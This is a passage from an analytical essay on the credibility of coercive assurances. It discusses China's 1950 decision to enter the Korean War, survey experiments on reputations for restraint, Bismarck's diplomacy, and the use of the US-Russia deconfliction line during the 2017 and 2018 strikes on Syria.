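In the early hours of 3 October Zhou summoned Panikkar. According to the Chinese record, *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950, Wilson Center Digital Archive), he said that China could not ignore an American crossing of the parallel. He did not mention sending troops. The verb he used for China's response, *guan*, means roughly to take a matter in hand. He also doubted that Washington would feel bound by an agreement among the American, British and French foreign ministers not to cross the parallel without UN approval. Panikkar agreed, and said that MacArthur was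 putting heavy pressure on his government.

Panikkar also pointed out that American troops might cross within twelve hours, while India would need eighteen to receive his telegram and act on it, so any peace plan might come too late. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

Zhou's warning became more definite and gained an exception as it passed through Delhi and London. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that China would send troops if US forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Kim found no Chinese document containing this exception, though Zhou did speak specifically of American troops.

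Acheson thought Zhou was probably bluffing. On 4 October he told British diplomats that "showing hesitation and timidity" would be the greater risk, and that it was too late to stop an advance already under way. American intelligence suspected that the Chinese were using Panikkar to influence Western policy. In *The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State*, Wilkinson (1950) reported that the prevailing opinion in Hong Kong after the crossing was still that China was unlikely to intervene. But in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, Ovodenko (2007) finds that even American officials who doubted that China would intervene became more worried as the warnings came in.

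Under Truman's September conditions, an announcement that China intended to enter the war should have stopped the advance. Zhou came close to announcing this, but he sent his message through an ambassador the Americans distrusted, and they decided for themselves that it didn't meet the conditions.

### Three weeks in October

The UN General Assembly approved the advance on 7 October, and American troops began crossing the parallel at about the same time. On 6 October, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had written to Nehru that the UN command would do nothing that "could be construed as a threat to China's security". He said that only Korean troops would be stationed near the Chinese frontier.

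Panikkar passed this message to the Chinese on 10 October. By then the Americans had crossed the parallel, the line that China had named, and the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leading committee, had already voted on 5 October to send troops. Beijing could no longer check such a promise by watching whether the Americans stopped at the parallel. It could only wait to see whether they stopped farther north, and it would have less time to respond if they didn't.

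China's leaders still hadn't settled whether to fight. On 2 October Mao drafted a telegram telling Stalin that China would, but most of his colleagues objected that afternoon, so he told the Soviet ambassador that China would hold back for now. On 5 October, after China's warning had failed and while Stalin was pressing for troops, the leaders voted to intervene, but their decision depended on Soviet weapons and air cover. On 11 October Stalin told Zhou that Soviet aircraft could not help for at least two months, and the next day Mao called off the intervention. On 13 October he and the Politburo reversed themselves again and decided to intervene without the aircraft.

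Meanwhile MacArthur kept moving the line beyond which only South Korean troops were supposed to operate.

| Date | Northern limit for American troops | What China was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | A line from Chongju in the west to Hamhung in the east, well north of Pyongyang | Preparing its warning |
| 19 October | A new line, mostly 30 to 40 miles south of Manchuria | Starting to send troops across the Yalu, the border river |
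| 24 October | None | Moving into position, a day before its first major attacks |

MacArthur's superiors had relaxed their limits too. In September, Chinese entry would have ruled out the advance. On 9 October, the Joint Chiefs told him to keep fighting if he met major Chinese units, as long as he thought he had a reasonable chance of success.

China sent its troops into Korea secretly. According to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, neither MacArthur nor Washington knew that the first divisions had crossed. Each move north therefore looked safer to the Americans, because they had seen no Chinese response to the last one. Secrecy gave China the advantage of surprise, but it also hid the evidence most likely to make the Americans stop.

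### The November assurances

Chinese troops inflicted heavy losses on several South Korean and American units in late October, then broke off the fighting in early November. On 8 November American aircraft began bombing the Korean ends of the Yalu bridges. Two days later six members of the Security Council, including the United States, Britain and France, introduced a draft resolution that promised to respect the Chinese border.

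An earlier draft, published by the State Department (1950), called on China to withdraw and affirmed that "if this action is taken" UN forces would hold the frontier inviolate. That wording could imply that the frontier would not be safe if China stayed. At a news conference on 16 November, Truman described a version without this condition (Truman Library, 1950). He said UN policy was to hold the frontier inviolate and to protect legitimate Chinese interests near it. These included power stations on the Yalu that supplied Manchuria.

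Truman added that the United States had "never at any time entertained any intention to carry hostilities into China". He said that if the Chinese believed otherwise, someone was deceiving them.

But under the resolution, UN forces would leave only after Korea had a stable, unified and democratic government. Even if the assurances were sincere, China would have had to accept the end of North Korea and, probably, UN troops on the Yalu until then. Britain was then proposing a demilitarized strip south of the river, which China could have verified for itself. Truman answered "The statement speaks for itself" when a reporter asked whether the statement ruled out a buffer zone.

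On 24 November MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to reach the Yalu and end the war. The Chinese counterattacked the next day and drove UN forces out of North Korea by the end of December. The Soviet Union vetoed the border resolution on 30 November. That day Truman complained in a statement (Truman Library, 1950) that China had attacked despite "prolonged and earnest efforts" to convince it that America had no aggressive intentions. He also told reporters that using the atomic bomb was under active consideration.

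### Why did Mao decide to fight?

In *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), Allen Whiting argued that China intervened reluctantly, out of fear for its border. He worked from Western intelligence, Chinese newspapers and Beijing's radio broadcasts, and concluded that serious military preparations began only after Inchon. If Whiting was right, clearer signals or an earlier halt might have kept China out.

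The archives have undermined Whiting's dates. On 7 July China decided to form a new army on the Korean border, and on 12 July Mao told a North Korean envoy that 320,000 men were ready if Pyongyang wanted them. But they do contain evidence of the fear Whiting described. On 4 August Mao told the Politburo that if the Americans won, they would become conceited and threaten China. On 13 August Gao Gang, who commanded the north-eastern region, asked his officers whether they would rather fight the Americans in Korea or wait and fight them in China.

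Thomas Christensen returned to the question in 1992 with access to some of Mao's telegrams. Cebul and colleagues quote his conclusion that the crossing of the parallel convinced Mao that war was inevitable "regardless of the details of subsequent American coercive diplomacy". In terms of the bombed-plant example, the crossing had lowered *p*, the probability that the attacker's aims were limited, so far that no later promise could raise it enough. This would explain why Bevin's message and Truman's November statement had so little effect.

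Mao's decision on 12 October to call off the intervention fits this account less well. If he was certain that the Americans would attack China, he had a strong reason to fight while North Korea still had an army. But he may have thought it better to wait until he had Soviet aircraft.

In a 2011 book, *Worse than a Monolith*, Christensen emphasized poor coordination within both alliances. Gregg Brazinsky, in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 11* (Xia, Brazinsky and colleagues, 2012), summarizes the argument that divided alliances sent mixed signals, which helped the war escalate. Even if Truman's promise was sincere, the Chinese had to weigh it against MacArthur's visit to Taiwan and the shifting limits they heard about from the British, the Indians and the North Koreans.

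In *China's Road to the Korean War*, Chen (1994) argued that China did more than react to the United States. As Kim summarizes his argument, Mao wanted to promote revolution in Asia and maintain its momentum in China. By late August he meant to send troops to speed up a North Korean victory, or at least prevent a defeat. Chen reads Zhou's warning to Panikkar as a way to gain time and justify an intervention that China was already preparing. If Chen is right, Mao wanted the Americans off the peninsula altogether, so an assurance about the border could not have satisfied him.

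Kim accepts that Mao was eager to intervene in July and August, but attributes this mainly to domestic politics. After the war began, people in Chinese cities withdrew their savings, hoarded rice and medicine, and spread rumors that Chiang was about to return. A quick North Korean victory would have calmed them. After Inchon, a quick victory was no longer possible, and Mao became cautious. Kim's best evidence against Chen is that Mao twice backed away from intervention in October, which is hard to explain if he was determined to spread revolution.

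Mao may also have been bargaining with Stalin. The historian Shen Zhihua thinks Mao left his 2 October message to Stalin ambiguous to get better terms and win over his colleagues. Scholars argued for years over that message because the text in the Russian archives differed from the telegram published in China. Kim concludes that Mao drafted the Chinese version but never sent it. If so, the draft is good evidence of what Mao wanted that morning, but not of what China had decided.

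### Would a halt have kept China out?

China might have stayed out of the war if UN forces had stopped at the 38th parallel at the end of September. In May Mao had said that China would stay out if the Americans did not cross the parallel, and Zhou gave Stalin the same condition on 2 July. Mao was willing to drop that condition while North Korea was winning, but after Inchon he and Zhou used talks and threats to try to keep the Americans from crossing the parallel.

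Kim's 2016 article argues that crossing the parallel was not decisive, partly because Mao declined to send troops when the crossing was clearly about to happen. But the first reason his other article lists for the 5 October vote is the decision to cross. The crossing alone probably wasn't enough to bring China in, but without it Mao would have found it much harder to overcome a leadership that mostly opposed the war. A halt at the parallel would probably have kept China out that autumn, though North Korea would have survived and could have invaded the South again.

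Halting farther north, at the peninsula's narrow neck between Pyongyang and Wonsan, would have come too late to keep Chinese troops out of Korea, but it might have delayed the fighting. On 14 October Mao wrote to Zhou that if the enemy held those two cities and did not advance for six months, "our troops will not attack Pyongyang and Wonsan". China would use the time to train and equip its troops with Soviet weapons, and then discuss whether to attack.

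Kim believes this prospect explains the decision of 13 October. Peng Dehuai, who was to command the Chinese force, argued that the Americans would halt near the neck once Chinese troops appeared. China could then gain a buffer zone without fighting. Kim thinks Peng had learned of MacArthur's September limit from a North Korean envoy. If so, the measures meant to reassure China made intervention look safer.

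In the bombed-plant example, a target that resisted a limited attacker lost 30 more than one that accepted the strike. But if China could occupy a buffer zone without a fight, resisting would leave it no worse off than doing nothing if the attacker was limited, and better off if the attacker was unlimited. China would then send troops in no matter how much it trusted the assurance.

The hope of avoiding a fight probably explains only part of China's decision. In *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*, sent on 13 October, Mao (1950) proposed concentrating attacks on South Korean troops in the first phase, so he expected some fighting. On 19 October the North Koreans told Peng that MacArthur had abandoned the halt and ordered an advance to the Yalu. China went ahead with the intervention that day, and Peng moved his planned defensive line north.

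A halt at the neck would also have required South Korean troops to stop, but the American limits had never applied to them, and their government wanted the whole peninsula. Mao thought the South Koreans would find it hard to attack from Wonsan if the Americans stayed in Pyongyang. Even so, the United States would have had to restrain its ally for six months while China built up its army, without knowing whether Mao would then attack.

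## Does a record of restraint make later promises believable?

In November 1950, President Truman assured China that he had no designs on its territory, but he had already broken his January promise to stay out of the Chinese civil war. A better record might have made him easier to believe. He lacked a reputation for restraint, which is others' belief, based on a state's past conduct, that it will not press further once its demand is met. Cebul and colleagues argue that strong states need this reputation most, because their strength makes their promises harder to believe. They also argue that a state can build it without weakening its threats, which would offer a way around Pauly's assurance dilemma.

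### Two ways a record could help

A state's past restraint can be evidence of what it wants. In the example of the bombed weapons plant, the target put the chance that the attacker's aims were limited at 0.4, and would have accepted the strike only if that chance were above 0.5. Suppose that, after getting what they demanded, attackers with limited aims stop nine times in ten and those with unlimited aims stop three times in ten. If the target knows that this attacker stopped in one earlier dispute, it should raise its estimate to 0.67, which is high enough for it to accept the strike. The earlier restraint is weaker evidence if the attacker had run short of troops, since an attacker with unlimited aims would probably have stopped too.

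A record of restraint can also give a state a reputation that it would lose by breaking its word. The target then needs to believe only that the attacker expects to make demands of others later and wants them to give in, not that the attacker is benign. This could help with a commitment problem. In the border fortress example, a target that had handed over the fortress would keep only 0.1 by fighting, so it might concede as much as 0.9. The attacker could therefore gain 0.4 by breaking an agreement to divide the prize equally, and it will keep its word only if its reputation for restraint is worth more than that.

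The lawyer Andrew Blandford writes that when states have broken security commitments, other states have formed alliances against them, armed themselves and refused informal cooperation. These consequences are serious, but they usually come later than the gains from a quick victory.

A reputation for restraint differs from the reputation for honesty in Sartori's model. A state caught bluffing may still have kept every agreement it made.

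### An experiment with a fictional Chinese demand

Cebul and colleagues tested their argument in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent played a foreign policy adviser to a fictional US president in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Senkakus, uninhabited islands in the East China Sea that Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyus. If Washington refused, China would harass American patrols to push US forces out of nearby international waters. The Chinese president added that he looked forward to peaceful relations once the dispute was over.

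The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the area and also varied China's record. Everyone read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide the Paracel Islands, another disputed chain. In one version China had kept to the deal, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate.

Respondents rated how likely China was to challenge US forces if Washington refused the demand, which measured the credibility of the threat. They then rated how likely it was to do so even if Washington gave in, which measured the credibility of the assurance. They also chose one of four responses to the demand, ranging from accepting it to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died.

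| | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of a restrained record |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of China's assurance (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Credibility of China's threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | About zero |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

A record of restraint made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist, and no less convinced that China would carry out its threat. But it increased trust only modestly. Average confidence in China's assurance that it would leave American forces alone rose from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "as likely as not". Even when China had a good record, then, the average respondent thought it about as likely to break the assurance as to keep it.

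China's greater power reduced respondents' confidence in its assurance, as Cebul and colleagues had predicted. But it increased their belief in the threat by about twice as much, and a stronger China met less resistance overall. This fits poorly with the researchers' view that America struggles to coerce others because it is so strong. They reply that the median respondent thought China had only an even chance of carrying out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat more convincing. If a target already believes the threat, more power might add little except fear of later demands. Many targets of the United States may well be in this position, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers also did not find that a good record helped a strong China more than a weak one.

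The wording of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect of the record. Respondents read what China had done and what Vietnam thought of it. In the restrained version Vietnam was grateful, and in the other it doubted that China would ever be satisfied. Some respondents may have adopted Vietnam's conclusion instead of drawing their own. Because every respondent read one version or the other, the results also can't show whether restraint raised confidence or pressure on Vietnam lowered it.

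Ordinary Americans giving advice about uninhabited islands are also a poor stand-in for a government that fears for its survival. In an online appendix, Cebul and colleagues reran the analysis on the roughly 300 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. In this group, a good record reduced willingness to resist about 1.5 times as much as in the full sample, while Chinese power had no clear effect on it. This is mildly encouraging, but these respondents are still very different from heads of government.

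In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) tried to separate the effect of a broken promise from that of the aggressive behavior that usually goes with it. In his experiment, 1,515 Americans read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup. Some also read that the buildup departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace. This information lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 on a four-point scale, but belief in Japan's by only 0.16. It had no clear effect on willingness to work with either government. An attacker that breaks its word may therefore lose credibility with rivals but keep its allies' cooperation, which would leave it with less to lose from breaking a promise.

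### Evidence from real threats

Sechser's study of real threats supports the same conclusion. It found more resistance to attackers that were nearby, had a record of aggression or could project power. Of these three, an attacker's conduct is the easiest to change, because it can't move farther away and would be reluctant to give up its long-range forces.

Cebul and colleagues note that Sechser acknowledges his data can't prove that fear of further demands explains the resistance. A country that has suffered one attack may also resist the next out of hatred, or because the attacker now asks for more.

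The evidence also concerns bad records more than good ones. A state with no history of aggression toward the target may never have had a reason or an opportunity to attack it. To support an assurance, an attacker would instead need a record of winning a concession and then stopping.

### Do states acquire reputations at all?

Some scholars doubt that governments judge one another by past behavior. They have mostly argued about reputations for resolve, but their reasoning also applies to restraint.

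Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996 that people attribute an adversary's behavior to its character when they dislike the behavior, and to circumstances when they welcome it. An adversary that backs down therefore doesn't gain a reputation for weakness, because observers assume that circumstances forced it to. By the same logic, a target would attribute an attacker's aggression to its nature but its restraint to circumstances such as a nervous ally or a shortage of bombs, so the restraint wouldn't earn the attacker a good reputation. Caspar Weinberger explained away Soviet concessions in much this way.

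Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted an opponent's behavior from whether it had backed down before. They looked instead at its power and its interests in the dispute.

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) reply that governments use past behavior to infer those interests. Once they conclude that a rival cares little about an issue, they may not mention the events behind that conclusion. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain would not fight for them. He reasoned that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had always negotiated over its colonies instead of using force, most recently in Rhodesia. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would miss this reasoning.

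In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's analysis of disputes between 1816 and 2001, a state that had yielded without fighting the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. The risk of a challenge from states other than the one it had yielded to also rose, by about 60 percent. A critic writing in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries but rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

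These results make it more plausible that governments remember restraint, but they don't show it directly. An attacker that stops after getting what it demanded hasn't yielded to anyone. If it stops before then, its target may consider it restrained, but everyone else may consider it weak.

### Leaders and states

A target also has to decide whether to judge a promise by the current leader's record or the country's. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, studied this question for reputations for resolve. In an online experiment, 1,804 people read about a dispute between two unnamed countries. Participants put the chance that one of the countries would stand firm at 80 percent if it had done so in earlier disputes and 35 percent if it had backed down.

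Part of that reputation came from the leader's own record. Among participants who read that the leader had complete control of foreign policy, the country's past behavior changed the estimate by 51 percentage points if the same leader had been in charge at the time and by 28 points if a different leader had. The leader's own record mattered less when the leader had little control. Renshon and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in a more realistic scenario about Iran. In the historical data, however, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a change of leader made no clear difference.

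If reputations for restraint work similarly, a new president inherits much of the country's record, good or bad. A president about to leave office has less reason to protect that record, because the benefits will go mostly to successors and a personal reputation will soon be of little use in foreign policy.

### Bismarck's Germany

Cebul and colleagues cite Otto von Bismarck, the first chancellor of the German Empire, as a leader who deliberately built a reputation for restraint. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, he declined to annex Austrian territory. After the German victory over France in 1871, he presented Germany as a satisfied power and made a series of treaties to reassure its neighbors. France and Russia did not form an alliance against Germany until the 1890s, after he left office.

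Bismarck's restraint had limits, and other governments knew it. Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, and its later restraint never reconciled the French to the loss. In 1875 the German press hinted at another war with France, and Britain and Russia warned Germany against starting one. Four years of peace had evidently not convinced them that Germany wanted nothing more. Bismarck's restraint toward Austria in 1866 came partly from fear that France would intervene if the war went on, and that fear reveals little about his long-term aims.

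Bismarck's treaties may have done as much as his reputation. In 1887 he secretly promised that Germany would stay neutral if Austria attacked Russia. His successors let that treaty lapse in 1890, and within four years Russia had allied with France. This suggests that Russia relied on Bismarck and his treaty more than on any general belief in German restraint. As Cebul and colleagues acknowledge, the example doesn't involve a particular coercive demand, so it can't show that a good record persuaded a target to comply.

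### How much damage does one breach do?

A single breach can outweigh several years of good behavior. In the earlier example, attackers with limited aims stop nine times in ten, and those with unlimited aims stop three times in ten. After the target has seen an attacker stop twice, the probability that the attacker's aims are limited rises from 0.4 to 0.86. If the attacker then breaks its word once, the probability falls to 0.46 and the target resists. The American return to war with Iran in 2026 could similarly reduce trust among governments that had taken earlier restraint as a good sign.

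A breach does more damage to a state's credibility when attackers with unlimited aims can easily imitate restraint. If such attackers stop eight times in ten, each case of restraint is such weak evidence of limited aims that one breach cancels about six of them. A breach does less damage if an attacker with limited aims might easily have done the same, for example after the target killed some of its soldiers.

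*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) found that after a state withdrew from a treaty, the other members ratified fewer agreements with it. The damage spread further into other areas of cooperation when the withdrawal had larger material consequences. Withdrawing from a treaty is usually legal and much less alarming than an attack. But if broken assurances work the same way, a renewed bombing campaign should do more harm to an attacker's reputation than a missed deadline for lifting sanctions.

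Reputations also fade as leaders and circumstances change. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed in their main analysis that the effect of a past dispute declines to nothing over ten years. Cebul and colleagues think the decline may be uneven, with a reputation lasting until some shock makes others reconsider it. They concede that a good record may ease near-term fears but not insecurity that lasts for decades. A government that gives up a weapons program has to worry about both the near term and the decades after. Libya agreed to give up its weapons programs in 2003 after seeking assurances that the United States would not press for regime change, and the United States intervened against its government eight years later.

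## What did warning Russia achieve in the 2017 and 2018 strikes on Syria?

An attacker can announce a strike in minutes, without the years it takes to build a reputation for restraint. In April 2017 and April 2018, the United States bombed Syria to punish chemical attacks that it blamed on President Bashar al-Assad's government. Russian troops were in the country supporting Assad, and the United States wanted to hit his forces without fighting the Russians. It already had a telephone line to the Russians for preventing accidents.

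### The deconfliction line

On 30 September 2015 Russia started bombing in Syria, where an American-led coalition was already bombing the jihadist group Islamic State. According to Dawn, American officials were furious that they got only a vague warning about an hour beforehand. Three weeks later the two countries signed a memorandum on air safety. According to Ferdinando's *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria*, it specified radio frequencies and rules of conduct for aircrews and set up a communication line on the ground, but did not provide for sharing targets or intelligence.

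The line connected the American air operations center in Qatar with Russia's Khmeimim air base in western Syria. When Reuters visited the Qatar center in August 2017, two native Russian speakers were handling 10 to 12 calls a day (VOA's *As Syria War Tightens, US-Russian Military Hotlines Hum*). The heads of the two militaries, Joseph Dunford and Valery Gerasimov, also spoke directly. In summer 2017 the coalition added a line for ground forces, with a Russia specialist and four interpreters in Kuwait.

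Hamilton, the first head of the ground cell, explains in *Russian and American De-Confliction Efforts in Syria* (2018) that US law barred the Pentagon from cooperating with Russia there. A caller could say where aircraft would be flying, or that a strike was endangering someone's troops, but the two sides could not plan operations together.

Even so, a call could stop an attack. In September 2016, coalition aircraft aiming at Islamic State killed dozens of Syrian government soldiers by mistake. Weiss and Ng (2019) report in *Collision Avoidance* that Russian officers called on the hotline to object and the Americans stopped the attack at once.

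### An hour's notice at Shayrat

On 4 April 2017 a nerve agent killed dozens of people in the rebel-held town of Khan Sheikhoun. The Pentagon concluded that the aircraft responsible had flown from Shayrat air base. International investigators later blamed the Syrian government too, though Syria and Russia denied it.

Defense News' *The DoD's play-by-play of the Syria missile strikes* (2017) gives the timetable of the American response. President Trump's order reached the Pentagon at 4:30 p.m. Washington time on 6 April. Two destroyers launched Tomahawk cruise missiles at 7:40, and 59 of them hit the base at 8:40, striking aircraft, hardened shelters, fuel, ammunition and air defenses. The planners did not target the runway or anything that might hold chemical weapons. They also avoided a Russian camp at the north end of the base, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. missile strike in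 Syria dashes hope of improving ties with Russia* (2017).

Up to 100 Russians were at Shayrat. According to a New York Times article preserved by News Sniffer, an American official said they got 60 to 90 minutes' notice of the missiles but no advice on whether to shelter or leave. *Russian Air Defense and the US Strike on Al-Shayrat* records Russian accounts that put the notice at two hours. If the American official was counting back from impact, the Russians heard no more than half an hour before the launch. They would still have had time to move people before the missiles hit, but Moscow would have had hardly any time to object before they were fired.

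A drawback of warning Russia was that Russia could alert Syria. Justin Bronk, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Russia vows to strengthen Syrian air defences after US strike* (2017), thought the Russians would have passed the warning straight to the Syrian air force, which could then fly out its working jets and alert its defenses. Eyewitnesses cited in The Daily Beast's *U.S. Told Russia About Syria Raid in Advance* said that Syrian forces did move people and equipment. The Pentagon still counted about 20 destroyed aircraft.

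This loss of surprise made the warning evidence of limited aims. An attacker that wanted to punish Assad could let some jets escape and still hit fuel tanks and bunkers, but one that wanted to destroy his air force could not accept their escape.

The warning was more informative to Russia than to Syria, however. An attacker willing to kill Russians would have had little reason to warn them, so the call was good evidence that Russian troops were not a target. But an attacker determined to overthrow Assad would probably also have wanted to avoid killing Russians, and might have made the same call before the first raid of a long campaign.

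### Did Russia get a warning in 2018?

On 7 April 2018 another chemical attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites connected with chemical weapons. Lieutenant General Kenneth McKenzie said in CENTCOM's *Department of Defense Press Briefing by Pentagon Chief Spokesperson Dana W. White* (2018) that 76 were fired at the Barzeh research center in Damascus, 22 at a storage site near Homs, and seven at a bunker a few miles from the storage site.

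Russia gave a different account of the attack. Its defense ministry said that Syria had shot down 71 of 103 missiles, and listed several air bases among the targets (Interfax's *Syrian air defense troops destroyed 71 cruise missiles during Saturday's attack*). McKenzie said that Syrian defenses had stopped none of the missiles.

The attackers disagreed about what they had told the Russians. In the briefing transcribed as CNN's *U.S. and Its Allies Attack Assad's Chemical Facilities* (2018), Dunford denied giving advance notice of the strike. He said the United States had only used the line to clear airspace, as it did every day, and had not revealed the targets. He thought the Russians "may not have found anything unusual" in the call. But the French defense minister, Florence Parly, said that France and its allies "ensured the Russians were warned beforehand" to avoid escalation, Gulf Times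 reported.

A source in the French presidency gave a third version, reported in Mediapart's *France warns more strikes will meet any further use of chemical arms*. The source said that President Macron had spoken to Vladimir Putin the day before without telling him that the strike was coming that night, and that the military contacts took place once the operation had begun. The Polish research institute OSW wrote in *Russian reactions to the air raids on Syria* (2018) that Russia heard about the attack through military channels just before it began, but did not learn the targets.

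These accounts may describe the same call. McKenzie said that tankers and intelligence aircraft took off hours before the missiles landed, so a message sent after the operation began could still have arrived before the first explosion. Parly had reason to call that message a warning, since France wanted to show that it had been careful, and Dunford had reason to call it routine, since the Pentagon could not legally cooperate with Russia.

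If Dunford's description is right, the call was a poor signal of restraint. An attacker loses very little by giving routine notice without revealing the targets, so one planning a much larger campaign could do it just as easily.

A week of public threats had already removed most of the surprise. Trump told Russia to "get ready" for missiles, and the Russian military reportedly asked for the coordinates of the targets, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Seeks Advanced Warning of U.S. Airstrikes in Syria, Media Reports* (2018). Two days before the strike, Suomenaro and Hesse (2018) reported in *Military Movements after the April 2018 Chemical Weapons Attack* that Syria and its allies were moving forces out of the way. The attackers had again chosen targets that a warning could not save. McKenzie accepted that people might have left the three sites, but said that some of the equipment there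 could not be moved.

Russia sent warnings too. Gerasimov had threatened to shoot down missiles that endangered Russian servicemen and to strike the places they were launched from. After the strike, the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russian generals had told the coalition where Russia's "red lines" were on the ground, and that the strike had not crossed them (Today FM's *US Kept Syria Missile Strikes Within Russian 'Red Lines'*). Lavrov had an interest in presenting the limited strike as a success for Russian threats. But if his account is true, the coalition knew which places to avoid, and Russia could tell within hours whether the coalition had avoided them.

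### What Assad heard

The deconfliction line did not reach the Syrian government. Jim Mattis, the US defense secretary, said in 2017 that the Americans held deconfliction conversations with the Russians and not with the regime. Unlike Russia, Assad needed to know whether the strike was a punishment or the start of his removal.

Assad had to rely on public statements made after the missiles had landed. Mattis said on the night of the 2018 strike that "right now this is a one-time shot". The next morning his spokeswoman, Dana White, said the strike was not an attempt to depose the Syrian regime. But Trump had said the allies were prepared to continue until Syria stopped using chemical weapons. Asked to reconcile these statements, White said what happened next depended on Assad.

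Her answer implied a coercive assurance but left its terms unclear. Reporters asked Mattis and White whether a chlorine attack would bring another strike, and neither gave a clear answer. Chlorine mattered because Washington had apparently tolerated earlier attacks with it. Assad could tell that a large gas massacre risked another strike, but not exactly what he had to give up to avoid one.

Costantino Pischedda and Erica Borghard foresaw a version of the assurance dilemma in 2013, when President Obama was considering a strike on Syria. In *Obama's Syria Dilemma*, published in The National Interest, they warned that if Obama stressed the pain to come, Assad might expect punishment whatever he did, but if Obama stressed the strike's limits, Assad might decide to ride it out.

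Events after 2017 fit the second possibility better. At the 2018 briefing a reporter noted repeated chemical attacks since Shayrat, and Mattis agreed. He had already said that Assad "did not get the message last year". Assad more likely kept using gas because he thought losing 20 aircraft was bearable. Nothing suggests that he did so because he expected the Americans to overthrow him anyway.

The record after April 2018 is better but harder to interpret. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer, though in 2019 the United States accused Syria of using chlorine in Latakia province that May. It did not bomb in response. The larger strike in 2018 may have deterred Assad. But his government also had less need for gas, because it was winning the war and the rebels in Douma had surrendered by the time of the strike.

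### How Russia responded

Russia did not fire on the attackers in either year. It protested more strongly in 2017, when it had undoubtedly been warned. Its foreign ministry suspended the air safety memorandum within hours, and its defense ministry called the strike "a blatant violation" of that agreement, according to TASS. Moscow also promised to strengthen Syria's air defenses and said it would cut the hotline.

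*Russia condemns U.S. missile strike on Syria, suspends key air agreement* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017) reports that, according to an American official, the Russians were still answering the phone after the strike. On 6 May, Gerasimov and Dunford confirmed that they were ready to restore the agreement in full. Russia announced another suspension in June, after an American jet shot down a Syrian one, but Weiss and Ng found that the line never shut down. Russia could show its anger by publicly suspending the agreement while keeping the protection that the calls gave its pilots.

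McKenzie said the channel with Russia worked before, during and after the 2018 strike. OSW judged Russia's reaction weaker than in 2017, although the 2018 strike was nearly twice as large and Russia had received less notice, or none.

### Was it the warning or the size of the strike?

That comparison suggests that something other than the warning held Russia back. A third clash came between the two strikes, in February 2018, when Syrian troops and Russian private contractors attacked a post in Deir ez-Zor province where American soldiers were stationed with their Syrian partners. The Americans called the Russian headquarters repeatedly before and during the fight. Russian officers disowned the attackers, and the Americans destroyed the attacking force.

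| | What the Americans told Russia | Harm to Russians | Russian military reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shayrat, April 2017 | Missiles were coming, an hour or two ahead | None reported | None |
| Deir ez-Zor, February 2018 | Repeated warnings that they would defend the post | Many contractors dead or wounded | None |
| Chemical sites, April 2018 | Airspace notice, without targets | None reported | None |

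Russia held back all three times, so these cases can't show what it would have done without a warning. They do show that it would tolerate a good deal. But Moscow could deny its ties to the contractors, and it might have found the deaths of uniformed Russian soldiers at Shayrat much harder to ignore.

Russia may also have been less able to respond than its weapons suggested. Russian specialists cited in *Russian Air Defense and the US Strike on Al-Shayrat* said that its best air defense missiles in Syria could hit cruise missiles only within about 40 km, and Shayrat is more than 100 km from Khmeimim. Moscow could have retaliated against American ships or bases, but OSW thought that Russia feared further escalation, lacked the means to change American policy by force and still hoped for a meeting between Putin and Trump.

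The choice of targets probably mattered most. Trenin (2018) wrote that the lead-up to the 2018 strike brought the United States and Russia closer to a direct collision than at any time since the early 1980s, but that the strike itself was limited and careful. Gerasimov had threatened a military response if Russian lives were in danger, and the strike did not endanger any. The 2017 target was a base with Russians on it, so careful aim alone might not have been enough. A Russian officer who saw missiles approaching without warning could have taken them for an attack on his own men, and the call reduced that risk.

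The channel worked best for such messages because both militaries wanted to avoid an accident and Russia could soon check whether its camp was intact. The operators had also practiced on small matters every day. Both sides kept the conversations private, which made it easier to keep talking while their governments traded insults.

Communicating with Russia worked much less well when Russia wanted a dangerous situation. In June 2016 Russian aircraft bombed al-Tanf, a base in southern Syria that the coalition used. The Americans called to stop them, but the aircraft struck again 90 minutes later. Hamilton describes how Russian forces deliberately raised tensions to force a conversation about something they wanted, then backed off once they had it.

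A credible threat of force sometimes made up for the lack of a shared interest. Hamilton gives an example in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022). In 2017 the Russian commander in Syria, Vladimir Zarudnitsky, told his American counterpart, Stephen Townsend, to evacuate the base at al-Tanf within 48 hours or face attack. Townsend asked whether they were going to talk or fight, and said that if they were going to fight, he would hang up and tell the base to defend itself. Zarudnitsky said he preferred to talk.

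## What do inducements add to a threat of force against a weapons program?

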